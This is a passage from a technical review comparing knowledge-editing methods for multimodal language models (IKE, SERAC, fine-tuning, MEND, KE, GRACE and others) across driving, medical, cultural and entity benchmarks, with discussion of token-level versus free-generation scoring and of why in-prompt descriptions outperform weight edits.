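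| | KE | 46.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 79.9 | 18.7 | 48.8 |
| | MEND | 51.3 | 47.2 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 75.3 | 41.8 |
| Visual semantic | IKE | 63.5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 19.4 | 26.1 |
| | SERAC | 29.0 | 30.0 | 29.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| | FT-LLM | 49.2 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 16.1 | 14.5 |
| | FT-Alignment | 28.9 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 27.8 |
| | KE | 47.8 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 74.6 | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| | MEND | 41.2 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 23.3 |
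| User-specific | IKE | 75.7 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 18.9 | 22.9 |
| | SERAC | 42.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 13.6 |
| | FT-LLM | 58.2 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| | FT-Alignment | 42.4 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 10.9 | 23.4 |
| | KE | 54.9 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 79.5 | 10.8 | 23.7 |
| | MEND | 50.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 98.5 | 85.4 | 14.5 |

FT-LLM is always the best parameter editor on text questions, but IKE beats it by 9.6 points on entities, 14.4 on visual semantic knowledge and 17.5 on user facts. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Scores between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 50, so an average over 293 independent items has a standard error of at most $50/\sqrt{293} \approx 2.9$ points.

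FT-Alignment's text reliability is again the unedited model's score, so it serves as the baseline. Over that baseline, IKE adds 27.8 points on entities, 34.6 on visual semantic knowledge (gestures) and 33.3 on user facts, while FT-LLM adds 18.2, 20.3 and 15.8. IKE's lead over FT-LLM grows from entities to gestures mainly because IKE gains more, and from gestures to user facts because FT-LLM gains less.

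Du and colleagues conclude that visual semantic and user-specific knowledge are harder to edit than entities, citing lower reliability and portability. On LLaVA-1.5, however, IKE's reliability is the same for gestures as for entities and 12 points higher for user facts. The portability scores are also hard to compare because the questions test different skills.

On questions with a picture, IKE leads the best parameter editor by 10.4 points on entities, 10.5 on visual semantic knowledge and 14.1 on user facts. FT-Alignment is the runner-up on visual semantic knowledge, as it is on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Changing how the model converts pictures for its language model seems to work better for gestures than changing the last language layer. But on LLaVA-1.5, FT-Alignment falls from 51.4 to 40.7 when the test uses a different photograph of the same gesture, so part of what it learned applied only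 to the original photograph. IKE loses less than a point, but with the new rule in the prompt, the model may be able to answer without using much detail from either photograph.

All of these scores are low compared with those on earlier benchmarks. Du and colleagues note that simple fine-tuning of LLaVA reached 99.59% reliability on VLKEB, Huang and colleagues' entity benchmark. FT-LLM reached 53.9% on Du and colleagues' own entity edits.

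### The lead on the other two models

IKE's lead on text questions is large on MiniGPT-4 but almost disappears on BLIP-2. The "unedited" column in this table uses the FT-Alignment scores.

| Model | Knowledge | Unedited | SERAC | FT-LLM | IKE | IKE's lead over FT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Visual entity | 20.9 | 20.9 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 2.7 |
| | Visual semantic | 18.2 | 18.3 | 33.4 | 35.6 | 2.1 |
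| | User-specific | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Visual entity | 31.9 | 31.9 | 49.2 | 56.4 | 7.2 |
| | Visual semantic | 24.9 | 27.1 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 11.0 |
| | User-specific | 21.1 | 21.1 | 39.7 | 61.6 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual entity | 35.7 | 35.7 | 53.9 | 63.5 | 9.6 |
| | Visual semantic | 28.9 | 29.0 | 49.2 | 63.5 | 14.4 |
| | User-specific | 42.4 | 42.2 | 58.2 | 75.7 | 17.5 |

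IKE's lead is smallest on entities and largest on user facts for both MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. The order is reversed on BLIP-2, but the differences there are small enough to be noise. No method worked well for user facts on BLIP-2, where even IKE added less than six points to the unedited model's score.

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 both use Vicuna, a language model trained to follow instructions, whereas this version of BLIP-2 uses OPT, which is smaller and older. Du and colleagues attribute LLaVA's better results to its size and its ability to follow instructions. That ability would matter particularly for IKE, which relies on the model to infer from examples how to use a new fact. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of instruction training.

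When the question came with a picture, BLIP-2 scored higher with IKE than with FT-LLM, by 6.0 points on entities, 11.3 on visual semantic knowledge and 3.7 on user facts.

### SERAC as an editor that rarely acts

SERAC's text reliability is within 0.2 points of the unedited model's in eight of the nine rows above. The exception is visual semantic knowledge on MiniGPT-4, where SERAC scores 2.2 points higher.

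Most likely, the scope classifier almost never found a match and sent nearly every text question to the base model. If it had found matches and the counterfactual model had answered badly, the scores would almost certainly differ from the unedited model's. On BLIP-2, the counterfactual model is OPT-125M, which is a small fraction of the base model's size and very unlikely to match its score to within a tenth of a point on all three kinds of knowledge.

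This changes the meaning of SERAC's locality scores, which are between 98.7 and 100 throughout. Du and colleagues suggest that good retrieval accuracy may explain them, but an editor that never acts would also score 100. The scores alone are therefore no evidence that SERAC can tell related questions from unrelated ones.

This failure varies between tests. In the starting row of the paper's repeated-edit test on LLaVA-1.5, SERAC's image reliability on visual semantic knowledge is 41.1 and its image locality is only 34.5, so it acted on many picture questions in that run. *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2025) reports 98.6% reliability for SERAC on LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the LLaVA family. In some other studies, SERAC has the opposite problem and applies edits to questions they should not affect.

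### Side effects on other questions

Despite its lead, IKE changes many answers that the edit should not affect. Its image locality on LLaVA-1.5 is 17.4 for entities, 19.4 for visual semantic knowledge and 18.9 for user facts. This means that when the prompt contains an edit, more than four in five answer tokens on unrelated picture questions differ from those of the unedited model. IKE also has the lowest text locality of the six editors on every model and for every kind of knowledge.

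Most parameter editors do no better on image locality. FT-LLM scores 16 to 20 on LLaVA-1.5, KE 8 to 19 and FT-Alignment 9 to 11. MEND is the exception, at 75 to 85, probably because its training penalizes changes to unrelated answers. MEND is therefore IKE's strongest competitor when both reliability and locality matter, but it trails IKE on text reliability by 12 points for entities, 22 for visual semantic knowledge and 25 for user facts.

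The same locality score means different things in practice for IKE and FT-LLM. A fine-tuned layer affects every later question. IKE affects a question only if the system puts the edit in the prompt, and the test does this even for unrelated questions. IKE's 19% locality score therefore shows how much harm a wrongly supplied edit can do. The system that selects the edits determines how often that happens in use.

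### Portability

On entities, IKE also has the best portability on LLaVA-1.5, at 51.3 against 48.8 for KE. On visual semantic knowledge, FT-Alignment is ahead, at 27.8 against 26.1. On user facts, KE has 23.7, FT-Alignment 23.4 and IKE 22.9. The differences on visual semantic knowledge and user facts are less than two points, too small to rank these editors.

KE has a clearer advantage on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, where it has the best portability for all three kinds of knowledge. For user facts on MiniGPT-4, for example, it scores 19.9, compared with 11.9 for IKE. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that parameter editors are better at applying new knowledge in a new context.

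The evidence for that is mixed, because FT-LLM also edits parameters and does badly. On LLaVA-1.5, it scores 14.5 on visual semantic knowledge, while SERAC scores 20.7. If SERAC's scores are close to those of the unedited model, they can serve as a rough baseline for portability, and the fine-tuning apparently made the model worse at these questions. A last layer trained to produce "the penalty spot" might well interfere with producing "black" when the question is about the colour of a referee's top. KE's advantage therefore can't be due simply to changing weights.

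No editor reaches 30% on visual semantic or user-specific portability. A model that can repeat the new offside rule when asked directly still usually fails to use it to pick out the right referee.

### What the test assumes

IKE always receives the right edit, so its scores leave out any errors from searching through hundreds of stored edits. FT-LLM and the other parameter editors don't need this search.

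The entity and gesture edits are also false, which might help or hinder a method that works by contradicting what the model has learned. IKE's lead over FT-LLM does not depend on this counterfactual content, because for both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 it is largest on the user facts, which contradict nothing the model had learned.

The comparison also depends on how FT-LLM was tuned. Du and colleagues gave it 30 or 40 steps per edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses one step for BLIP-2 and, among newer models, one for Gemma 3 and ten for InternVL3.5. Its learning rate for BLIP-2 is also much lower, at $10^{-5}$ instead of Du and colleagues' $2 \times 10^{-4}$. More or larger steps make the new answer more likely but usually do more damage elsewhere, so FT-LLM results from different papers are not interchangeable.

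### Token-level scoring and free generation

If Du and colleagues' code follows the usual practice of teacher forcing, a failed edit can earn partial credit, as in the earlier penalty-spot example. But token scoring can also penalize a correct answer. Suppose the reference answer is "penalty spot" and the edited model would reply "At the penalty spot". Its first choice, "At", counts as wrong. The evaluator then supplies "penalty", and the model correctly predicts "spot", so it scores 50%. This may partly explain why IKE scores only about 60% on LLaVA-1.5, even with the new knowledge in its prompt.

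*The Mirage of Model Editing* measures how much each feature of the usual scoring inflates the results for text-only models. It applies six editors, which change or add parameters, to three language models. Average reliability was about 96% on each of three datasets with the usual scoring, but between 39% and 56% when the models generated their own answers and another language model judged them.

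Conventional scoring cuts off the output at the length of the reference answer. In the controlled tests, scores dropped most when the output instead continued until the model ended it. On Llama-3-8B, a version of fine-tuning fell from 100% to 20%, and ROME fell from 95% to 48%. The drops were smaller when the prompt included task instructions, with fine-tuning falling from 75% to 53% and ROME from 78% to 56%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one produced "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

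The paper leaves out in-context editors, so it can't show whether IKE's scores would fall as far. Another study of text-only models, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), includes in-context methods and finds that different ways of scoring mostly rank the editors in the same order. One exception was MEMIT, a parameter editor related to ROME. On one dataset, it barely beat the unedited model when scored on the model's top choices, but did three times as well when scored on generated answers.

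Papers still differ in how they evaluate edits. *KLOD* uses teacher forcing, while *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation one of its core measures, citing the limitations of the older method.

### Driving scenes

*ADS-Edit* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a driving dataset, allows a direct comparison of the two ways of scoring with pictures and a prompting method. It contains 5,057 questions about road scenes, 1,078 of them for testing. The questions cover perception, such as spotting an obstacle; understanding, such as knowing a traffic rule; and decisions about what the driver should do next. This is more like knowing what a referee's signal means than knowing a fact about a footballer. Some questions come with a single image, others with several camera views or a short video.

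The tests compared four methods on two models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which contain the same 7-billion-parameter language model. "Prompt" puts the right answer into the input text. AdaLoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additional matrices instead of the full weights. For each edited question, GRACE stores a vector and a trained replacement, which it substitutes when a later question produces nearly the same vector inside the model. WISE trains a separate copy of some of the model's weights and uses it for questions that seem to concern an edit. GRACE and WISE are memory-based editors, but their memories hold vectors or weights instead of text.

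In the table, "tokens" means teacher-forced token accuracy. "Free" means the model wrote its own answer and a language model judged whether the meaning was right. The "new scene" columns show results for the same question asked about a different scene that has the same answer.

| Model | Method | Reliability, tokens | Reliability, free | New scene, tokens | New scene, free | Text locality, tokens | Text locality, free |
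|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Prompt | 94.3 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 84.5 | 11.9 |
| | AdaLoRA | 78.0 | 56.7 | 75.8 | 53.3 | 85.5 | 40.5 |
| | GRACE | 100.0 | 89.5 | 28.2 | 45.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | WISE | 99.1 | 76.0 | 95.8 | 73.6 | 94.2 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | Prompt | 90.6 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 97.0 | 89.6 | 61.0 |
| | AdaLoRA | 79.9 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 82.3 | 41.4 |
| | GRACE | 100.0 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
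| | WISE | 94.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 | 62.2 | 94.2 | 70.1 |

Under token scoring, prompting scores lower on reliability than both GRACE and WISE. With free generation it scores highest, and its lead over AdaLoRA grows from 16 to 41 points on LLaVA-OneVision and from 11 to 33 on Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues explain that the prompted model gives the right meaning without copying the exact words, which lowers its score under token scoring. The other three methods lose reliability when the model has to write the whole answer.

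If the same happened in MMKE-Bench, its token scores would understate IKE's lead over fine-tuning. This is plausible but untested, since the models, methods and questions all differ. The prompt here is also simpler than IKE's and contains the exact reference answer, so a reliability score near 98% mostly shows that these models can use an answer they are given.

Token scoring overstated the text locality of prompting. On LLaVA-OneVision, text locality fell from 84.5 with token scoring to 11.9 with free generation, so an irrelevant driving instruction in the prompt seems to change most of this model's free answers to general-knowledge questions. Qwen2-VL's answers changed less, with a text locality of 61.0 under free generation.

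GRACE's results on MMKE-Bench resemble SERAC's. It has perfect token-level accuracy on the original question but scores only 28% to 30% on a new scene, and its locality is 100. Its edit presumably applies to little beyond the edited input, so the base model answers the rest.

With AdaLoRA, decisions were harder to learn than perception or understanding. Prompting, GRACE and WISE did about equally well on all three. This is consistent with the LLaVA-1.5 results, where fine-tuning gained less on user facts than on entities while IKE's gains held up, though the comparison here is between types of driving question.

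### Medical images

In *MultiMedEdit*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 2,751 medical test questions. "Understanding" questions ask the model to interpret an image together with clinical information. "Reasoning" questions use several images, for instance to follow how a lesion changes over time. The questions and answers come from existing medical datasets, so the models are edited to give true answers rather than invented ones. To find questions that models can't answer, they kept only those that one medical model, Radiology-Infer-Mini, had answered wrongly, but the models they then edited may already have been able to answer some of them.

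Wen and colleagues tested prompting, GRACE, WISE and LoRA, a fine-tuning method like AdaLoRA, on LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and the medical model HuatuoGPT. They describe prompting as strong on reliability and on reworded questions but poor on locality. The other methods had near-perfect locality, but their edits succeeded much less consistently. LoRA's reliability on understanding questions was 90% on HuatuoGPT but 19% on Qwen2-VL. On LLaVA-OneVision, GRACE scored 92% on the original understanding questions and 43% on reworded versions.

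On HuatuoGPT, LoRA rather than prompting scored highest of the four methods on reworded understanding questions, at 89%. Together with the BLIP-2 results, this suggests that the advantage of prompting depends on the model as well as the kind of knowledge.

Question type also affected the methods differently. On LLaVA-OneVision, WISE's reliability fell from 51% on understanding questions to 40% on reasoning questions, and GRACE's fell from 92% to 29%. On Qwen2-VL, GRACE's reliability rose from 88% to nearly 100%, but it scored only 7% on reworded reasoning questions. Wen and colleagues suggest that GRACE's stored values may act as shortcuts to the answer. If so, a near-perfect score on the original question would be weak evidence that the model can use the new medical knowledge.

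In a second medical benchmark, *MedMKEB*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add tests of portability and of resistance to adversarial changes. They find that existing editors fall short on both general and medical models.

### Newer models and missing links between pictures and facts

The driving and medical comparisons use models from 2024. Results for newer models come from CulturalBind, the benchmark in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. It covers 1,090 concepts, such as regional dishes, festivals and musical instruments. Each concept is a category, so an edit has to carry over to other examples of it, as an edit to a gesture must.

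Before any editing, the models were much better at describing these concepts from their names than at recognising them in pictures. The largest Qwen3-VL model tested, with 32 billion parameters, scored 77% on descriptions and 36% on recognition. GPT-5.2 scored 91% and 45%. Within each model family, the gap grew with size. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 29 points higher than the 4-billion version on descriptions but only 11 points higher on recognition. The models answered in free text, and another language model judged the answers.

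This suggests a different kind of failure from the one in the offside example. The model may already contain the information that a nadaswaram is a wind instrument with a flaring bell, and lack only the link between the picture and the name. An edit that added this link should, in principle, let the model use all the information it already has about the instrument.

The benchmark evaluates both parameter editors and memory-based ones, and they reliably taught the models to name the pictured concept. It also tests portability. One test shows the edited picture and asks for a fact about the concept, such as the region where people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings. Another asks about the concept's appearance without showing a picture. Portability was uniformly low, because the editors had attached a name to the picture without giving the model access to the facts it already associated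 with that name.

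## Why a description often works better in the prompt than in the weights

On LLaVA-1.5, IKE beat the best parameter editor by 14 points on text questions about gestures. Du and colleagues attribute this to the examples in the prompt, which they think help the model understand how the edit changes its knowledge, but they did not test this. The gap could also have other causes. A description holds many linked facts, and a weight update may capture only some of them. A prompt also acts on a different part of the network. Weight edits may change the wrong association or damage the model more generally.

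The studies of these mechanisms used text-only models, pictured entities or general questions about images, so applying their results to gestures or user facts is extrapolation. The benchmark by Du and colleagues can show only whether an explanation fits the scores.

### Many facts in one description

A description of the offside signal covers how the referee makes it, what it means and where play restarts. When the description is in the prompt, the model can attend to whichever part a question needs. Fine-tuning makes particular output tokens more likely after a particular input. Fine-tuning on a single question and answer about the restart therefore leaves the other facts out of the weights. Training on the whole description puts them there, but the model may then fail to recall them.

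*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in two text-only models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained the models to predict each token of a short counterfactual passage from the tokens before it. One passage says that the activist Marek Edelman worked in London, then mentions the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising and a career in cardiology. The researchers then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in its passage, the worse the answers were, with drops of up to 56% on a measure of shared wording and 38% on a measure of similar meaning.

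Zhou and colleagues call the cause "context reliance". The model has learned to produce a fact after the text that preceded it in the passage, and an ordinary question doesn't include that text. To check this, they put the preceding text before the question, making sure it did not contain the answer, and the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The fact was therefore stored in the weights, but the question alone was not enough for the model to recall it.

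They also prove that a single training step can cause this in a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose the model learns a new answer from a text with one relevant word, $p$, and one incidental word, $q$. Let $\delta$ be the attention on $q$ divided by the attention on $p$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. After the step, the model gives whichever answer has the higher score:

| Words present | Score of new answer | Score of old answer |
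|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | $\eta$ | $1/(1+\delta^2)$ |
| $p$ only | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |

With $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the new answer scores 0.80 against the old answer's 0.50 when both words are present, but 0.57 against 0.71 when $q$ is missing. The proof requires $\eta$ to lie between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1, and it assumes a convenient strength for the old answer. It shows only that context reliance can arise, and Zhou and colleagues leave open what happens over many steps.

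Simple remedies did not work. Training on separate sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt recall of the early ones, probably because words such as "he" had nothing to refer to. Adding paraphrases made recall worse throughout. With Llama-3, breaking each passage into triplets and editing those with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to avoid disturbing existing knowledge, scored 35 on shared wording, while plain fine-tuning on whole passages scored 52.

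A different training objective did help. COIN, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole passage, which reduced the fall in the wording score from 42% to 23%. Part of the problem therefore comes from how editors train on a description, not from keeping it in the weights. The study did not include a prompt-based editor, so we can't tell from it how much of IKE's lead is due to context reliance.

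*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, each fact named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the question gave the description and asked for the name. The model answered almost every question correctly with the facts in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning. Prompting also did better on syllogisms and on an invented mathematical procedure whose rules the test combined in new ways. Of these tests, the procedure is the most similar to a gesture that triggers a rule.

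Prompting's advantage was smaller for reversed comparisons between nonsense words, and it nearly vanished when the only fact given about a new category was the broader category it belonged to. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and sometimes beat it, after the researchers added model-written rephrasings, reversals and inferences to the training data. Weights can evidently support flexible answers if the training data are rich enough, but a typical edit supplies only one question and one answer.

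*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result in the other direction. Models learned the grammar of an artificial formal language from examples, and fine-tuning did better than prompting when the test used the same language. A description of a gesture states its rule outright, and the prompt's advantage may depend on the model not having to infer that rule from examples.

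### Moving the prompt's effect into the weights

If a prompt works better because the training target for a weight edit is too narrow, a broader target should help. Context distillation provides one. A model with a document in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the same model without the document learns to give the teacher's answers. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as the model behaving as if the document were still in its prompt.

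Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, apply this idea to knowledge editing. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes all the probability towards one fixed answer, which can lead to overfitting when there is only one example. Their method adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(x \mid c, q) \,\Vert\, p_\theta(x \mid q)\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is a text stating the new knowledge, $q$ is the question and $x$ is the model's output. The KL term is zero when the model answers the same way with and without $c$. The first term favors the intended answer in case the model misinterprets the text. Qi and colleagues report better results than their baselines, including for sequential edits, but they tested only text.

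Later results suggest that a document alone is not enough to train a model well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the trained model reached 89% accuracy when the teacher saw both an article and the answer to the question, but 75% when it saw only the article. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that when the student learns from text it has written itself, training is least efficient where the document adds the most information the student could not have inferred. User facts would be an extreme case, because a model cannot infer the name of someone's pet from its training. They should therefore be among the hardest descriptions to move into the weights, which fits IKE's larger lead on them but has not been tested.

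### Two kinds of key-value memory

A prompt affects the model's answer through attention, while most weight edits change feed-forward layers. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two kinds of change have a similar mathematical form. Its editor, UniKE, uses both.

A feed-forward layer receives a vector $q$ and computes

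$$\mathrm{FFN}(q) = \mathrm{Act}(qW_K + b_K)\,W_V + b_V.$$

Each column of $W_K$ works as a key. The better it matches $q$, the more weight the layer gives to the corresponding row of $W_V$, which is the value. An editor can add new keys and values without touching the old ones:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{edit}}(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + \mathrm{Act}(qW_K^{\text{new}} + b_K^{\text{new}})\,W_V^{\text{new}}$$

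Attention also compares a query with keys and averages the matching values, but the keys and values come from the tokens in the input. Take one token of the user's question. Let $A$ be the sum of its exponentiated attention scores for the question's own tokens, and $B$ the sum for the tokens of a description placed in front of the question. Let $h_{\text{input}}$ and $h_{\text{know}}$ be the weighted averages of the values within each group. Attention normalizes over all the tokens together, so its output is

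$$\frac{A\,h_{\text{input}} + B\,h_{\text{know}}}{A+B} = \alpha\,h_{\text{input}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{know}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If $A = 1$ and $B = 3$, then $\alpha = 0.25$ and three-quarters of the output comes from the description. In the printed formula, a smaller $\alpha$ therefore adds more outside knowledge, although Pan and colleagues write that it adds less.

Both routes therefore add a vector to what the model is computing, and an editor can use both in the same layer. UniKE adds key-value pairs to the last four layers and, in those layers, replaces the demonstrations in the prompt with stored hidden states, the vectors the model computes from such examples. These are the results for correcting MiniGPT-4's answers to questions about images:

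| Version | Reliability | Different image | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added key-value pairs | 83.5 | 67.4 | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| Stored hidden states | 94.6 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 30.5 |
| Added pairs and ordinary IKE | 95.5 | 71.8 | 63.8 | 50.1 |
| Added pairs and stored hidden states | 95.9 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 85.3 |
| Full UniKE | 98.0 | 92.8 | 98.7 | 88.8 |

The hidden states carried over to new images much better than the added pairs did, but they also changed far more unrelated answers. Combining the two kept most of the advantages of each. Pan and colleagues tested on general visual questions and image captions, not gestures or user facts.

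The two memories share a form but need not be equally good at holding a description. In attention, the model computes a key and a value for every token of the description in each layer, using the surrounding text. The added feed-forward pairs are few and stay fixed after training on the edit. The derivation does not show how many pairs a description would need or whether training would find them.

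It does suggest one reason for IKE's poor locality. Exponentials are always positive, so $B$ is never zero and even an irrelevant description takes some attention away from the question. By contrast, an added feed-forward pair has no effect if its activation function outputs zero.

A stronger result comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They prove that a transformer block with some context in its prompt gives the same output as the block without that context but with altered feed-forward weights. Leaving out skip connections, the idea takes one line. Let $a$ be the attention output without the description, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the next weight matrix. Then

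$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2} \quad\text{gives}\quad (W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C.$$

This is a rank-1 change, like MEND's update for a single token. But $a$ and $a_C$ depend on the question, so a different question needs a different $\Delta W$. A prompt in effect produces a new weight change for each question, whereas a parameter editor makes one change that has to work for every later question. That difference seems to explain the prompt's flexibility better than the prompt's location in the network does. This argument is still theoretical. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the proof and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

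### Editing the wrong link

Suppose a model identifies the man in a photograph as Joe Biden, and an edit makes it answer "Donald Trump". Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, found that a model edited this way often gives the same answer when asked for Biden's full name without a picture. They conclude that the edit connected the two names instead of connecting the picture to Trump's, so the model still recognises Biden and then gives Trump's name.

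Their benchmark, EC-Bench, tests this in three ways. One asks for the old person's name in text alone. The other two show the picture and ask for a fact, such as which university the person attended, that would be true of the old person or of the new one. A good edit should score low on the first two and high on the third. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Editor | Names new person from picture | Confuses names in text | Gives old person's facts | Gives new person's facts |
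|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

Nothing would cause the unedited model to confuse the names, so its score of 26.1 is probably partial credit from the scoring. KE and MEND almost always produced the new name but left the old person's facts in place. IKE did best on both kinds of fact, here and on Qwen-VL. But on MiniGPT-4 it scored 70.6 on the old person's facts, hardly better than the unedited model's 73.0 (lower is better).

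IKE and SERAC also confused the names. Neither changes the model's weights, so a bad association there cannot be the cause. With IKE, the new name is in the prompt, and the model may copy it no matter which person the question is about. Wu and colleagues, however, treat the confusion as one problem common to all the editors.

When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the first layers of LLaVA's language model, confusion stayed near the unedited level. It rose when they edited the middle layers and approached 100% in the deep ones. Moving MEND to shallow layers reduced its confusion score from 97.2 to 59.7. A possible explanation comes from earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that shallow layers work out which entity the input refers to and later layers retrieve facts about it. An edit to a late layer therefore comes after the model has recognised Biden. Shallow edits helped less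 with the questions about facts, so they solve only part of the problem.

Something similar is plausible for gestures, because FT-LLM, KE and MEND all edit late language layers. After the offside edit, a model might still classify the substitution signal as a substitution and have learned only to output "the penalty spot". It might then give the same answer to a text question about where play restarts after a substitution. This would fit the results on pictured gestures, where FT-Alignment, which works on the visual side, does better than the other parameter editors.

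But the gesture benchmark has no question that would reveal the confusion. Wu and colleagues also analyze only entities, whereas a gesture may not have one familiar name that the model can swap for another. The offside edit is also supposed to change some text answers, so a changed answer is not necessarily a fault.

This explanation fits user facts less well. They have no old identity to replace, yet IKE's lead over FT-LLM was largest on them for two of the three models. Identity confusion may make gesture edits harder, but it can't be the main reason for IKE's lead overall.

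### General limits of changing weights

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that even small weight edits put a model's other abilities at risk. Their starting point is that a layer's hidden vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For $n$ inputs, the typical size of the variation in direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_k$ is a singular value of the matrix of hidden vectors. If an edit shifts a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

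$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

They prove that shifts of equal size cause a larger relative change in directions where the singular value $\sigma_k$ is smaller. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest, so the same shift is about 128 million times larger, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If repeated edits push in the same direction, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

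The analysis assumes that each edit is small and that the directions stay stable. The second assumption fails as edits accumulate because the weak directions drift quickly, which Ren and colleagues expect to make matters worse. More seriously, the theorem follows directly from the definition of $R_k$ and, as the paper acknowledges, does not show that edits push along weak directions or that those directions affect the model's answers. If they don't affect the answers, even a huge relative change in them would be harmless.

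To connect the theory to behaviour, Ren and colleagues compared $R_k$ with editing scores over a sequence of edits. For ROME, larger changes went with worse scores on all four criteria, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Both quantities can change as edits accumulate, so the ROME correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other.

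The experiments are more persuasive. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model judged them. Two of the baselines use external memory. GRACE's memory holds vectors, while SCR retrieves relevant text and puts it in the prompt. These are the results for simple facts on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Method | Reliability, one edit | Reworded, one edit | Portability, one edit | Reliability, many edits | Reworded, many edits | Portability, many edits |
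|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 42 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 9 | 46 | 35 | 8 |
| GRACE | 31 | 3 | 4 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| SCR | 85 | 84 | 42 | 90 | 90 | 45 |

SCR was far ahead even after one edit. GRACE also leaves the original weights alone, yet it nearly always failed on reworded questions, so avoiding damage to the weights is not enough. SCR's advantage seems to come from giving the model the new knowledge as text it can read.

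Ren and colleagues also tested events with several participants and attributes, which are closer to a gesture description than single facts are. Most parameter editors did poorly after one edit and almost completely failed after many. AlphaEdit, which had worked fairly well on simple facts, got much worse, while SCR was best in nearly every setting. This supports the idea that linked facts are particularly hard for weight edits, though the evidence is again only from text.

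General damage to the model is a poor explanation for the gesture results. Those came from single edits, so damage could not accumulate. And if damage to other knowledge had limited the parameter editors, they should have had worse locality than IKE, but IKE had the lowest text locality of all.

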